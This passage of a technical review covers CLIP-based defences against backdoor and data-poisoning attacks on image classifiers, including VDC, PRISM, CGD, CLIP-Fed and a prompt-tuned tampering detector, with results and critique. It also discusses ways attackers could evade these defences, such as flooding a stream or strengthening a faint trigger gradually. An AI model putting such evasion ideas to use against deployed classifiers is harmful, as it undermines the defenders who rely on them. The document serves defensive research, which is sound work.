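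Zhu and colleagues tested six attacks with about 9% to 10% of the data poisoned. The table gives the average share of poisoned images flagged, then the share of clean images flagged. CT and SPECTRE are conventional detectors. CT had access to trusted images amounting to 4% of the data, while SPECTRE and VDC had none.

| Dataset | VDC | CT | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% / 2.8% | 97.9% / 0.5% | 77.2% / 22.3% |
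| ImageNet, 100 classes | 99.9% / 1.6% | 80.7% / 0.4% | 45.6% / 50.5% |
| ImageNet, 10 dog breeds | 98.7% / 4.1% | 63.2% / 0.7% | 87.4% / 46.3% |

VDC found almost all the poisoned images for every trigger, while CT found none of WaNet's on either ImageNet subset. The dog breeds are the hardest test for VDC because a wrong label there is close to the right one. VDC still flagged nearly all the poisoned images, but with more false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues replaced InstructBLIP with another model, Otter, VDC still found more than 96% of the poisoned images for each attack on CIFAR-10.

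CT raised fewer false alarms than VDC throughout, and on CIFAR-10 the choice between them made little practical difference. After Zhu and colleagues removed the flagged images and trained a new classifier, the average ASR was 1.6% with VDC and 2.0% with CT, compared with 98.0% without filtering.

VDC judges each image against a fixed standard, so the number it flags depends on the data. In the CIFAR-10 test, it would flag about 5,750 images, 78% of them poisoned. With no poison, the same false alarm rate would produce about 1,400 false alarms. The count therefore gives some evidence of whether the dataset is poisoned, unlike CGD's ranks. But the defender would need to know the dataset's normal false alarm rate, and a small attack would be hard to notice. At a tenth of the poison rate, where Zhu and colleagues report almost unchanged performance, only a quarter of the flagged images would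 be poisoned.

The method also takes much more work than CGD. With six questions per image, CIFAR-10 requires 300,000 answers from InstructBLIP, and ChatGPT has to judge 100,000 of them. A defender could save time by asking fewer questions, but accuracy was lower with fewer questions.

Zhu and colleagues state that VDC is unsuitable for clean-label attacks, because every question about the label would get the right answer. Their six attacks include SIG, which Xu and colleagues use as a clean-label attack, but Zhu and colleagues also changed the labels. Their high detection rate for SIG therefore doesn't show that VDC can find correctly labelled poisoned images. CGD can find such images only through the suspect classifier's score, and VDC has no equivalent score.

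Vision-language models can also be used to check for the trigger instead of checking the label. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a defence for face recognition in which five vision-language models check each image for a trigger, and the image is flagged if at least three detect one. In principle this could find a sticker on a correctly labelled face, but the models have to detect the trigger and recognise it as out of place, which seems doubtful for a slight warp or a faint pattern.

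### Ordinary labelling mistakes

Even a wrong label may be an ordinary mistake rather than an attack. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used two human relabelings of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to measure how common mistakes are in data that nobody is known to have attacked. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of images according to the first relabeling and 15.7% according to the second. The two relabelings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images, so it isn't always clear whether a label is wrong. CIFAR-10 is much cleaner, with test set labels that differed from the most common human judgement for 0.8% of images.

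These figures matter for CGD's thresholds. If ImageNet's training labels are about as unreliable as its validation labels, ordinary labeling errors alone could fill the highest tenth of CLIP scores. In a poisoned version of ImageNet, those errors could push some poisoned images out of that tenth. The excellent detection results on CIFAR-10 come from a dataset where the attacker caused almost all of the badly fitting labels.

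Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that 66 classifiers gave to the label, and examined the lowest 3.8%. Of these, 58% had wrong labels. Even when he selected only images where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the label, just 61% had wrong labels. Another 26% had correct labels but showed several labelled objects, such as a desk with a computer and a cup.

Vision-language models behave much like ordinary classifiers when they select images in this way. Guo fitted a curve on ordinary classifiers that predicts the share of wrong labels from the share of images selected. For 22 vision-language models not trained on ImageNet, the curve was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. The strictness of the selection rule seems to affect the share of wrong labels more than the kind of model does.

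Several methods use CLIP to look for labelling mistakes without considering attacks. *Sanitizing Manufacturing Dataset Labels Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes DeFT as a method that detects wrong labels using a positive and a negative text prompt for each class. LEMoN compares an image and its label with their neighbours in CLIP's embedding space.

DeFT and LEMoN are both less reliable on medical images. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, tested them on skin photos after giving 10% of the images wrong labels that a classifier might plausibly confuse with the correct ones. They measured F1, which combines the share of mislabelled images found with the share of flagged images that are mislabelled. LEMoN scored 30.6% and DeFT 15.3%, which is lower than the 18.2% that flagging every image would score. On CIFAR-100 with real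 human labelling errors, DeFT scored 75.0% and LEMoN 78.4%.

The method that Li and colleagues propose does use Shannon entropy, but with a correction for the label. They found that entropy alone could not separate a mislabelled mole from a correctly labelled one that was merely hard to classify, since the model was uncertain about both. They therefore gave the entropy a sign, which is positive when the model's prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't, and added up the signed values over the whole of training:

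$$\text{SEI}(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sigma_t\, H\big(p^{(t)}(x)\big), \qquad \sigma_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the prediction at epoch } t \text{ is } y,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy and $p^{(t)}$ is the model's probabilities at epoch $t$. The model is a version of CLIP that Li and colleagues trained on the suspect labels for 150 epochs. A hard but correctly labelled image may start with negative values and later gain positive ones, while the values for a mislabelled image tend to stay negative.

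To set the cutoff, they relabeled a random share of the images as a made-up extra class and took the average score of those images. This cutoff adapts to the dataset, unlike a rule that always flags a tenth of the images. On the skin photos, the signed sum scored 47.8% and the unsigned sum 35.3%. Replacing CLIP with an ordinary ResNet-50 gave 45.7%, so most of the gain came from following the training and little from CLIP.

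A detector like this could easily miss a backdoor. It relies on wrong labels being hard to learn, but a trigger makes them easy. Once the model has learned the trigger, its predictions on poisoned images match their labels, and the signed values turn positive. Li and colleagues did not test poisoned data, but an experiment in the VDC paper suggests that related methods have this problem.

In that experiment, Zhu and colleagues poisoned 9% of CIFAR-10 and randomly mislabelled another 10%. Confident learning and CORES, which detect labelling mistakes from a trained model's confidence or loss, found 36% and 48% of the bad images on average, although the randomly mislabelled images alone made up 53%. VDC found 99.4% and wrongly flagged 2.8% of clean images.

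Zhu and colleagues are less convincing when they also cite the experiment as evidence that poison detectors do badly on mixed data. The score of one such detector, SCAn, fell from 95.5% to 46.3%. But poison made up only 47% of the bad images, so a detector that found all the poison and ignored the innocent mistakes would have scored 47%. SCAn may therefore have been working almost exactly as intended. VDC's higher score shows that it finds both kinds of bad image, but doesn't show that it can tell them apart.

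The distribution of the flagged labels could help distinguish an attack from careless labelling. An attack with one target class gives all its mislabelled images the same label. In VDC's main CIFAR-10 test, about 4,500 flagged images would have the target label, while false alarms, if spread evenly, would add only about 125 to each class. Carelessness would not easily explain such a concentration, although a reference model that represents one class name poorly could produce something similar. An attacker could also reduce the concentration by using several target classes or fewer poisoned images. Neither CGD nor VDC uses this comparison, and it would not expose a clean-label attack.

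## Can CLIP catch triggered images while a classifier is in use?

CGD and VDC need the training data, which a company that buys a finished classifier may not have. PRISM, which Xu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, works without it. It uses CLIP to check whether each class the classifier predicts fits the picture.

PRISM needs the classifier's predictions, the class names and a frozen CLIP model. It doesn't read or change the classifier's weights, and it needs no labelled images.

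### Two predictions for every image

Each image $x$ goes through both models. The classifier predicts a class $\hat{y}$, and CLIP gives every class $i$ a score $S_i$. PRISM then computes a margin that measures how well CLIP's scores support the classifier's prediction:

$$\Delta(x) = \exp\Big(S_{\hat{y}} - \max_{i \neq \hat{y}} S_i\Big).$$

The margin is above 1 if CLIP also ranks $\hat{y}$ first and below 1 if it ranks another class first. The exponential keeps the margin between 0 and 1 even when the disagreement is very strong, so a few extreme images can't distort the averages PRISM computes later.

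If the margin exceeds a threshold, PRISM accepts the classifier's prediction. Otherwise it rejects the prediction and outputs CLIP's top class.

The earlier dog photo has cosines of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 for "dog", "cat" and "truck". These raw cosines differ so little that every margin would be close to 1. The published CIFAR-10 margins run from about 0.5 to 2, so the implementation presumably rescales the scores. Multiplying the cosines by ten gives 2.8, 2.2 and 2.0. If the classifier predicts "dog", the margin is then $e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$. If a trigger makes it predict "truck", the margin is $e^{-0.8} \approx 0.45$, and PRISM would probably output "dog" instead.

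### Learning what the task's images look like

A text anchor represents a class only through its name. CIFAR-10's dogs are blurry pictures 32 pixels wide, and their CLIP embeddings may not lie especially close to "a photo of a dog". PRISM therefore also builds a visual prototype for each class, which is the average CLIP embedding of the images it has accepted for that class so far. The final score combines both:

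$$S_i = \lambda \cos(z, c_i) + (1-\lambda)\cos(z, t_i),$$

where $z$ is the image's embedding, $c_i$ is the prototype and $t_i$ is the text anchor. By default, $\lambda$ is 0.5. When a new batch contains $n$ accepted images of class $i$, PRISM updates the prototype and rescales it to length one:

$$c_i \leftarrow \text{normalise}\left(\frac{N_i\, c_i + \sum z}{N_i + n}\right).$$

Here $N_i$ counts the images accepted earlier, so after a thousand images, a new one has about a thousandth of the weight. Xu and colleagues chose this cumulative average over one that favours recent images, which a burst of unusual pictures could shift quickly. However, the prototypes adapt slowly if the images change permanently, for instance when someone replaces the camera.

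On CIFAR-100, removing the prototypes raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 0.2% to 2.1% and lowered clean accuracy (CA) from 71.4% to 69.8%. Switching off the online updates raised the ASR to 5.0%. Both changes worsened results more on traffic signs, which CLIP recognizes less well.

A generative vision-language model can replace CLIP. The prototypes then come from the model's own image encoder, and the text score for a class is the log-probability that the model's answer starts with the first word piece of the class name. Class names that begin with the same word piece would therefore get the same text score. Xu and colleagues conclude that CLIP is accurate enough to make the slower generative models unnecessary in most cases.

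### How low a margin is too low?

One threshold for all classes would work badly, because CLIP recognises some classes more clearly than others. It might separate ships from everything else by a wide margin but often hesitate between cats and dogs. PRISM therefore tracks the mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and skewness $\gamma$ of the margins for each class, and sets the threshold at

$$\tau = \mu + \left[\zeta + \frac{\gamma}{6}\,(\zeta^2 - 1)\right]\sigma, \qquad \zeta = -2.$$

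Skewness measures asymmetry and is positive when the longer tail is on the high side. Without the skewness term, the threshold would be two standard deviations below the mean, which would reject about 2.3% of clean images if their margins followed a normal distribution. The term comes from the Cornish-Fisher expansion, a standard way to approximate the percentiles of a nearly normal distribution.

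Suppose the margins for "truck" have a mean of 1.2, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a skewness of 0.6. The bracket equals $-2 + 0.1 \times 3 = -1.7$, so the threshold is $1.2 - 1.7 \times 0.2 = 0.86$. Without the correction, the threshold would be 0.80. PRISM would reject an image with a margin of 0.83 only if it used the correction.

Positive skewness raises the threshold, which rejects more images, although Xu and colleagues write that it reduces false rejections. The correction still makes sense because the lower tail is short when the skewness is positive. Clean images then rarely fall far below the mean, so a margin of 0.83 is more suspicious than it would be in a symmetric distribution. Negative skewness lowers the threshold, which does reduce false rejections.

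The correction's main benefit is that one value of $\zeta$ suits many datasets. With the correction, −2 worked best on all four datasets that Xu and colleagues examined, but when they removed it, the best value varied from −2 on CIFAR to −3 on traffic signs. A defender without labelled examples of the attack can't tune $\zeta$, so a reliable default is useful. When Xu and colleagues retuned $\zeta$ without the correction, the ASR on CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

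PRISM computes these statistics from running sums of $\Delta$, $\Delta^2$ and $\Delta^3$, without storing images. Because skewness estimates are unstable at first, it phases in the correction over roughly the first 100 images.

After the warm-up, only accepted images update the statistics. This keeps most triggered images out, but it also excludes the clean images with the lowest margins. The recorded mean therefore rises, the spread shrinks and the threshold rises. If clean margins were exactly normal, the published formulas imply that the threshold would eventually settle where it rejects about 9% of clean images, instead of the intended 2.3%. This figure is calculated rather than measured, but the effect may help explain why PRISM's false alarm rates are higher than intended.

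### Results on CIFAR-10

The table adds PRISM to the earlier comparison of defences against 11 attacks, alongside simple averaging of the CLIP and classifier outputs. The rows for attack families give the range of attack success rates.

| | No defence | Averaged outputs | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 87.9–99.4% | 50.4–95.3% | 0.0% |
| Dynamic | 94.1–99.4% | 17.9–95.2% | 0.0–1.1% |
| Clean-label | 93.9–98.4% | 73.5–80.7% | 0.0–2.2% |
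| Clean-image | 99.2–100% | 96.3–100% | 1.1–4.4% |
| Average ASR | 96.4% | 75.7% | 0.8% |
| Average CA | 92.0% | 94.7% | 93.2% |

REFINE, the best of the earlier defences, left an average ASR of 14.3%. CLIP alone had a slightly lower ASR than PRISM, but its clean accuracy was 6.5 percentage points lower. PRISM was more accurate than the undefended classifier because CLIP's label was sometimes right where the classifier's was wrong.

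The differences between attacks in the PRISM column are not very informative. All its success rates are multiples of about 1.1%, which suggests that each test used only about 90 triggered images. With so few images, a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The average over all 11 attacks is more reliable because it covers nearly a thousand images.

The result also seems to depend on how common triggered images are. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Xu and colleagues varied the number of clean and triggered images. With 10,000 clean images, the ASR was 0.5% with 200 triggered images and 4.0% with 10,000. The 0.8% figure therefore probably applies to a classifier that encounters triggers only occasionally.

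PRISM worked about as well on other types of classifier. Xu and colleagues also ran nine of the attacks on two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and the average ASR was below 2% for every network and attack family. The average ASR also changed little, staying between 0.7% and 1.1%, when they varied the share of poisoned training images from 1% to 10%.

CGD did slightly better than PRISM on the same 11 attacks, with an average ASR of 0.2% and the same clean accuracy. PRISM needs no training data or retraining, but it leaves the backdoor in place, so it has to check every image for as long as the classifier is in use.

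PRISM with CLIP took only 12.5 milliseconds to check each image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, when images arrived one at a time. Of the nine defences that Xu and colleagues timed, it was between second and fourth fastest, depending on the number of images. Methods that repair the classifier's weights take most of their time at the start, so they compare better when there are more images.

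### Why CLIP has to decide and not vote

Averaging the classifier's scores with CLIP's gave the highest clean accuracy in the table, but most attacks still worked because the classifier was so confident in the wrong class. Suppose the classifier gives a triggered dog photo a score of 15 for "truck" and 3 for "dog". At a logit scale of 100, CLIP's scores are 20 for "truck" and 28 for "dog". The averages are 17.5 for "truck" and 15.5 for "dog", so the combined prediction is still "truck".

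When two models disagree about two classes, their average score favors the choice of the model with the larger lead. Here the classifier prefers "truck" by 12 and CLIP prefers "dog" by 8, so "truck" wins. Training on poisoned data tends to make the classifier's lead very large, because it rewards confident answers and the trigger reliably predicts the target label. Averaging probabilities instead of scores would still give "truck" a narrow win here, because the classifier gives "truck" more than 99.99% and CLIP gives "dog" 99.7%.

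A defender could give CLIP's scores more weight, but CLIP would then also overrule the classifier on ordinary images, where it is less accurate.

PRISM avoids this problem because its margin doesn't include the classifier's confidence. A backdoor determines which class the classifier predicts, but raising the classifier's score for that class doesn't affect whether PRISM accepts it. On ordinary images, PRISM can still accept the classifier's prediction when CLIP scores another class slightly higher. With a threshold of 0.86, for example, it keeps a prediction with a margin of 0.90. This lets PRISM benefit from the classifier being better at the task while rejecting predictions that CLIP rates as very unlikely.

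### How many clean images does PRISM reject?

Xu and colleagues calculate the true positive rate over triggered images that fool the classifier, and the false positive rate over clean images that the classifier labels correctly. Each rate is the share of those images that PRISM rejects. The table gives averages over the 11 attacks. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

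| Dataset | CLIP's own accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 99.5% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 99.1% | 10.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.8% | 98.0% | 13.8% |

PRISM found nearly all the triggered images on these datasets, but it rejected more clean ones where CLIP was less accurate. German traffic signs were an exception. They are much harder for CLIP to classify, yet PRISM found 96.3% of the triggered images and rejected only 6.8% of the clean ones. GCB, a clean-image attack, caused the highest false positive rates on all three datasets in the table, from 19.6% on CIFAR-10 to 39.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

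Some of these false positives don't reduce accuracy, because CLIP gives the image the same label as the classifier. Under the GCB attack on CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 88.6% of clean images correctly, and PRISM rejected 19.6% of those correct predictions, or about 17% of all clean images. If CLIP had mislabelled all of the rejected images, clean accuracy could not have exceeded 83%. It was 90.1%, so CLIP must have labelled many of them correctly. PRISM rejects a prediction that matches CLIP's label when the class's threshold is above 1 and the image's margin lies between 1 and the threshold.

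A rejection is still weak evidence of an attack. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images carry a trigger. At the CIFAR-10 rates, PRISM would reject all or nearly all of the 10, along with more than 500 clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The rejections work well for choosing which model's label to use, but an operator who investigated each one as a possible attack would spend almost all their time on false alarms.

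### When an attacker controls the stream

PRISM learns from the images it receives, so an attacker could try to corrupt its prototypes and thresholds by sending many triggered images. Xu and colleagues tested three versions of this attack on CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. In the flooding attack, triggered images made up more than 90% of the stream. The periodic attack alternated clean and triggered images in waves, and the mixed attack included triggered images from the start.

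The ASR stayed below 20% in all three, and clean accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points. This is far better than no defence, but the 20% limit is looser than the 15% limit Xu and colleagues use to define a successful defence in their main comparison.

They credit PRISM's resistance mainly to the rule that rejected images don't update anything. However, all the triggered images that pass the check are added to the target class. In a ten-class task where 900 of 1,000 images are triggered, about 10 of the 100 clean images would belong to that class. If PRISM wrongly accepted 0.5% of the triggered images, it would add four or five to the class, and nearly a third of the images behind the class's new statistics would be triggered. Each mistake also moves the prototype towards the attacker's images, which makes the next mistake a little more likely.

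The first images are a particular concern because PRISM has no reliable statistics yet. In another test on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used a first batch made up entirely of triggered images, followed by a stream in which 10%, 25% or 50% were triggered. The worst result was an ASR of 10.9%, for the Blend attack at 50%. With a clean first batch, the same stream gave 8.0%, so the high share of triggered images in the stream contributed more to the ASR than the triggered first batch did.

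Xu and colleagues say the text anchors protect PRISM until it has accepted enough clean images, because the anchors come from CLIP and don't depend on the stream. This explains why triggered images get low margins, but not why the threshold stays high enough to reject them. If PRISM estimated the target class's normal margin only from triggered images, the threshold would fall along with the margins. The threshold did not collapse this way in the test, at least when clean images soon followed.

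The trigger stayed the same throughout each of these streams. An attacker might start with a trigger so faint that PRISM accepts some triggered images, then strengthen it as the target class's prototype drifts. The cumulative average would slow this attack, but the published tests don't show whether it would stop it.

### Training CLIP to recognise tampering

A defender can also use CLIP to look for signs that someone has altered an image, regardless of what the image shows. In *Proactive Adversarial Defense*, Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2024) trained a CLIP-based detector to distinguish "clean" from "backdoored" images. It needs neither a suspect classifier nor the class names, so a defender can use it on training images as well as new ones.

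The training method is prompt tuning, which adjusts part of the text input and leaves both of CLIP's encoders frozen. Stein and colleagues placed three trainable vectors in front of the words "clean" and "backdoored". The vectors start as the word embeddings of "a photo of", and each has 512 entries, so training adjusts only 1,536 numbers. It moves the two text embeddings, $T_{\text{clean}}$ and $T_{\text{bd}}$, so that each kind of image is more similar to the correct one. The detector then flags an image with embedding $z$ if

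$$z \cdot (T_{\text{bd}} - T_{\text{clean}}) > 0.$$

The detector uses a single flat boundary in CLIP's embedding space, so it can find only traces of tampering that CLIP's frozen image encoder already captures.

Stein and colleagues used six kinds of trigger. In each test, they trained the detector on five and tested it on the sixth. Half of the test images were clean, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For the last two columns of the table, they also trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on the other. GTSRB is the German traffic sign dataset.

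| Unseen trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 → GTSRB | GTSRB → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan watermark | 96.1% | 94.9% | 76.5% | 80.2% |
| Trojan square | 96.4% | 95.7% | 78.5% | 81.8% |
| l2-inv | 93.9% | 94.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |
| l0-inv | 96.5% | 87.0% | 73.7% | 76.2% |
| BadNets square | 75.5% | 85.0% | 70.9% | 75.7% |
| BadNets pixels | 58.9% | 60.4% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Average | 86.2% | 86.2% | 73.5% | 75.3% |

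An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the same examples averaged 61.5% on CIFAR-10 and 64.0% on GTSRB, so CLIP's pretraining clearly helped. However, each "unseen" trigger closely resembled one in the training set. When Stein and colleagues held out the Trojan square, for example, they still trained the detector on the Trojan watermark. The lower accuracy on a new dataset suggests that the detector partly learned how tampering looks on one kind of picture.

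The tampering detector barely beat guessing on the BadNets pixel trigger, even though it had trained on the BadNets square. Stein and colleagues suggest that changing a few pixels hardly affects CLIP's embedding of the whole image. The detector relies on the trigger changing that embedding in a recognisable way. CLIP's insensitivity to small changes helps PRISM, because CLIP can most easily contradict the classifier's prediction when the trigger leaves CLIP's embedding unchanged.

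The two approaches therefore fail in different cases. The tampering detector might catch clean-label poison in a training set, which a comparison of images with labels would miss. It is unlikely to catch GCB, whose natural triggers leave no trace of tampering. It could also flag a harmless watermark, whereas PRISM would accept the watermarked image as long as the classifier's prediction still fits the image.

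False alarms would be a serious problem at this accuracy. If the detector made errors equally often on clean and triggered images, its 86.2% accuracy would mean that it wrongly flagged 13.8% of clean images. If 100 images in a stream of 10,000 were triggered, it would flag about 86 of them, along with about 1,370 clean images. PRISM's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 is less than half of 13.8%, and many of the images it rejects still get the right label.

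A defender should also be careful about using a detector that someone else tuned. Jindal and colleagues study backdoors that an attacker adds to CLIP during a form of prompt tuning in which a small network adjusts the prompt for each image. That network can amplify a tiny change in the image embedding into a large change in the text embeddings. Stein and colleagues' detector has no such network because it uses the same prompt for every image, but whoever tunes the prompt still decides which images count as clean.

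### Later detectors

*The Platonic Defense* (2026) returns to comparing models, but it uses several references and compares internal representations instead of class predictions. It protects self-supervised image encoders, which have no classes. The method relies on the tendency of independently trained models to represent images similarly. It learns an energy function that gives a low value when the suspect encoder's representation of an image fits those of clean references such as CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. A trigger that changes only the suspect encoder's representation should raise the energy. The theoretical guarantee holds only if the learned function is close to the ideal one.

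*DetectViT* (2026) uses no outside model. It looks for discrepancies between the attention heads of a suspect vision transformer, which requires access to the classifier's internals. It was the fastest method in its own comparison. The slowest took up to 4.29 seconds per image, more than 300 times as long as DetectViT, which implies that DetectViT took less than 15 milliseconds. That is close to PRISM's time, although the hardware may differ.

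The DetectViT tests include an attacker who trains the classifier to suppress the signals that the detector measures. Training the classifier can't suppress PRISM's margin, because that margin comes from CLIP's scores. The attacker would need a trigger that also changes those scores, or a way to tamper with CLIP.

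## Can training towards CLIP's judgements remove a backdoor?

PRISM can override a backdoored classifier's predictions, but the backdoor stays in the weights. CGD tries to remove the backdoor. It sorts the training images using CLIP's score and the classifier's own loss, then continues training the suspect classifier on them, partly by making it imitate CLIP.

Distillation is a standard technique that trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, called the teacher. Defenders used it against backdoors before CGD. *Backdoor Cleansing With Unlabeled Data* (2023) describes a method that resets some of a suspect network's weights and then uses distillation to restore its normal behaviour, without labels. CGD differs by using a teacher that never trained on the poisoned data.

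### CGD's three losses

Write $p_i$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the label supplied with image $i$, right or wrong. Write $q_i^{\text{CLIP}}$ and $q_i^{\text{clf}}$ for the two models' probabilities over all the classes. The losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}} = -\sum_{D_{\text{clean}}} \log p_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{un}} = \sum_{D_{\text{trig}}} \log (p_i + \epsilon), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \sum_{D_{\text{trig}}} \text{KL}\big(q_i^{\text{CLIP}} \,\|\, q_i^{\text{clf}}\big),$$

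and CGD minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}} + 0.025\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{un}} + 0.0005\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$.

The first loss trains the classifier on the clean subset in the ordinary way, which Xu and colleagues call relearning. The second, unlearning, has the opposite sign, so it lowers the probability of the supplied label for images in the triggered subset. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. The third pulls the classifier's predictions on the triggered subset towards CLIP's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

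Suppose the triggered subset contains a dog photo that an attacker labelled "truck". Unlearning makes the classifier less likely to predict "truck" for that photo, but doesn't favour any particular replacement. CLIP's guidance provides one by training the classifier towards "dog".

This training took 98 seconds on CIFAR-10. The table shows the average results across the four attack families when Xu and colleagues left out some of the losses.

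| Losses used | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| Relearning | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| CLIP's guidance | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Unlearning and relearning | 93.0% | 53.5% |
| Relearning and CLIP's guidance | 92.9% | 13.5% |
| All three | 93.1% | 0.1% |

### Why each loss fails alone

Relearning fails because the clean subset contains few or no triggers. If a backdoor feature is inactive on every image, training on those images provides no signal to change the weights that connect it to the target class.

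CLIP's guidance fails because the sorting tends to put clean images that CLIP misclassifies into the triggered subset, so the classifier learns CLIP's mistakes. Without relearning to preserve what the classifier already knew, its clean accuracy fell to 34.1%, far below CLIP's 89.8%. The ASR of 33.3% is therefore hardly a success, because the classifier has become unreliable overall.

The weakness of unlearning is less obvious, but the gradients suggest an explanation. Leaving out $\epsilon$, the effect of each loss on the classifier's score $z_y$ for the supplied label is

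$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{un}}}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - q_y^{\text{CLIP}}.$$

A backdoored classifier is very confident about triggered images, so $1-p_y$ is almost zero and unlearning barely starts. CLIP's guidance is strongest when the classifier is confident in a label to which CLIP gives a low probability. With the weights that CGD uses, the pull from CLIP is about 20 times as strong as the pull from unlearning when the classifier's probability for "truck" is 99.9%. Once that probability has dropped to 90%, the pull from unlearning is more than five times as strong as the pull from CLIP. So CLIP may first weaken the association between the trigger and the label, and unlearning may then remove what remains. This explanation rests on a calculation from the published losses, and the experiments did not test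 it directly.

CLIP's effect on clean-label attacks is harder to explain, because its predictions match the labels of these images. Unlearning and relearning together left the attacks' ASR at 93.8%, and adding CLIP's guidance reduced it to 0.0%. CLIP may help simply because it gives these labels lower probabilities than the classifier does. If CLIP gives a triggered airplane's label 95% and the classifier gives it 99.99%, training the classifier to match CLIP could lower its confidence enough for unlearning to take effect. Relearning meanwhile preserves the label for airplanes without the trigger, so the classifier has to stop relying on the trigger.

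However, unlearning correct labels can reduce clean accuracy. On German traffic signs, CGD lowered the average ASR of clean-label attacks to 2.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.7%. On the ImageNet subset, clean accuracy fell from 51.6% to 48.7%. These losses are not visible in averages over all the attacks, because CGD often raises accuracy against the other families. CGD's overall ASR was 1.0% or less on both datasets and on CIFAR-100.

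SigLIP or ImageBind can replace CLIP as the teacher. Using SigLIP for both the sorting and the guidance gave an average ASR of 2.3% on CIFAR-10, and using ImageBind gave 1.5%.

### Giving the clean subset to other defences

Older repair methods succeeded more often when they used CGD's clean subset instead of trusted images, but the improvement in average ASR over the 11 CIFAR-10 attacks depended heavily on the method. The last column uses a small subset, selected from a tenth of the poisoned data, that is about as large as the trusted set.

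| Method | How it repairs the classifier | Trusted images | CGD's full subset | CGD's small subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | removes neurons, then retrains | 34.2% | 31.0% | 37.4% |
| ANP | removes neurons sensitive to disturbance | 11.2% | 6.3% | 10.3% |
| I-BAU | trains against simulated triggers | 19.6% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| MCR | searches between models for a clean one | 56.2% | 10.9% | 59.3% |

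MCR improved greatly with the full subset but not at all with the small one, so it needed more images rather than better ones. Its clean accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.9%.

I-BAU's average barely changed, but its results against two attacks changed a lot. With the full subset, its ASR against BPP, a dynamic attack, fell from 91.6% to 13.1%, while its ASR against GCB rose from 12.8% to 86.4%. When Xu and colleagues average by attack family instead, I-BAU's result worsens from 17.3% to 23.3%. Its ASR against GCB was also high with the small subset, at 87.6%, so the number of images doesn't explain the failure. Some of GCB's wrongly labelled images may have passed the sorting.

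Fine-Pruning also did worse against some attacks, including SIG, where the ASR rose from 40.9% to 73.9%. The MCR figures need some caution because its average ASR on clean-image attacks is 1.0% in the main comparison, which conflicts with the 92.4% listed for GCB in the appendix.

A defender can also look for a clean subset without a vision-language model. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* selects images by how uncertain the classifier is about them throughout training, on the grounds that poisoned images are rarer and produce less uncertainty. This approach could work less well against FLIP, because FLIP's poisoned images are hard to learn.

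### Repair in federated learning

Federated learning spreads training over many clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the weights to a server, which averages them into a global model. The server has no training images to sort, and a malicious client can send it the weights of a backdoored model.

*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes CLIP-Fed, a defence for this setting. In each round, the server groups the clients' models by the similarity of their weights and keeps a cluster containing at least half of them, on the assumption that most clients are honest. It averages the models in that cluster, then retrains the result under CLIP's guidance to remove any backdoor that remains.

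The server generates its own retraining images with a multimodal language model, using prompts that place each class in varied scenes. It also adds noise to the images to imitate triggers. To choose the noise's frequencies, it puts a visible block of pixels on an image and finds the band of spatial frequencies that changes most. It adds noise only in that band, which leaves the images looking much the same.

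The first part of the retraining corrects the feature extractor, the part of the network before the output layer. A backdoor can pull the average features of the target class towards the triggered images. For an image of class $c$ with features $v$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(v,\,g_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq c} e^{\text{sim}(v,\,m_k)/\tau}} \;-\; \log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(v,\,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq c} e^{\text{sim}(v,\,t_k)/\tau}},$$

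where sim is cosine similarity, $g_c$ is CLIP's visual prototype for the class, $m_k$ is the global model's own prototype for class $k$, and $t_k$ is a text anchor. The loss pulls the features towards CLIP's picture and text embeddings of the right class and pushes them away from the other classes. The second part trains the whole model on the correct labels while a KL term pulls its predictions towards CLIP's.

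Unlike CGD, CLIP-Fed generates its own images on the server, so it already has labels for them and needs no unlearning. But it has no real triggered images, and CGD's relearning loss did little without them. CLIP-Fed therefore relies on its filter and the artificial noise in place of CGD's triggered subset.

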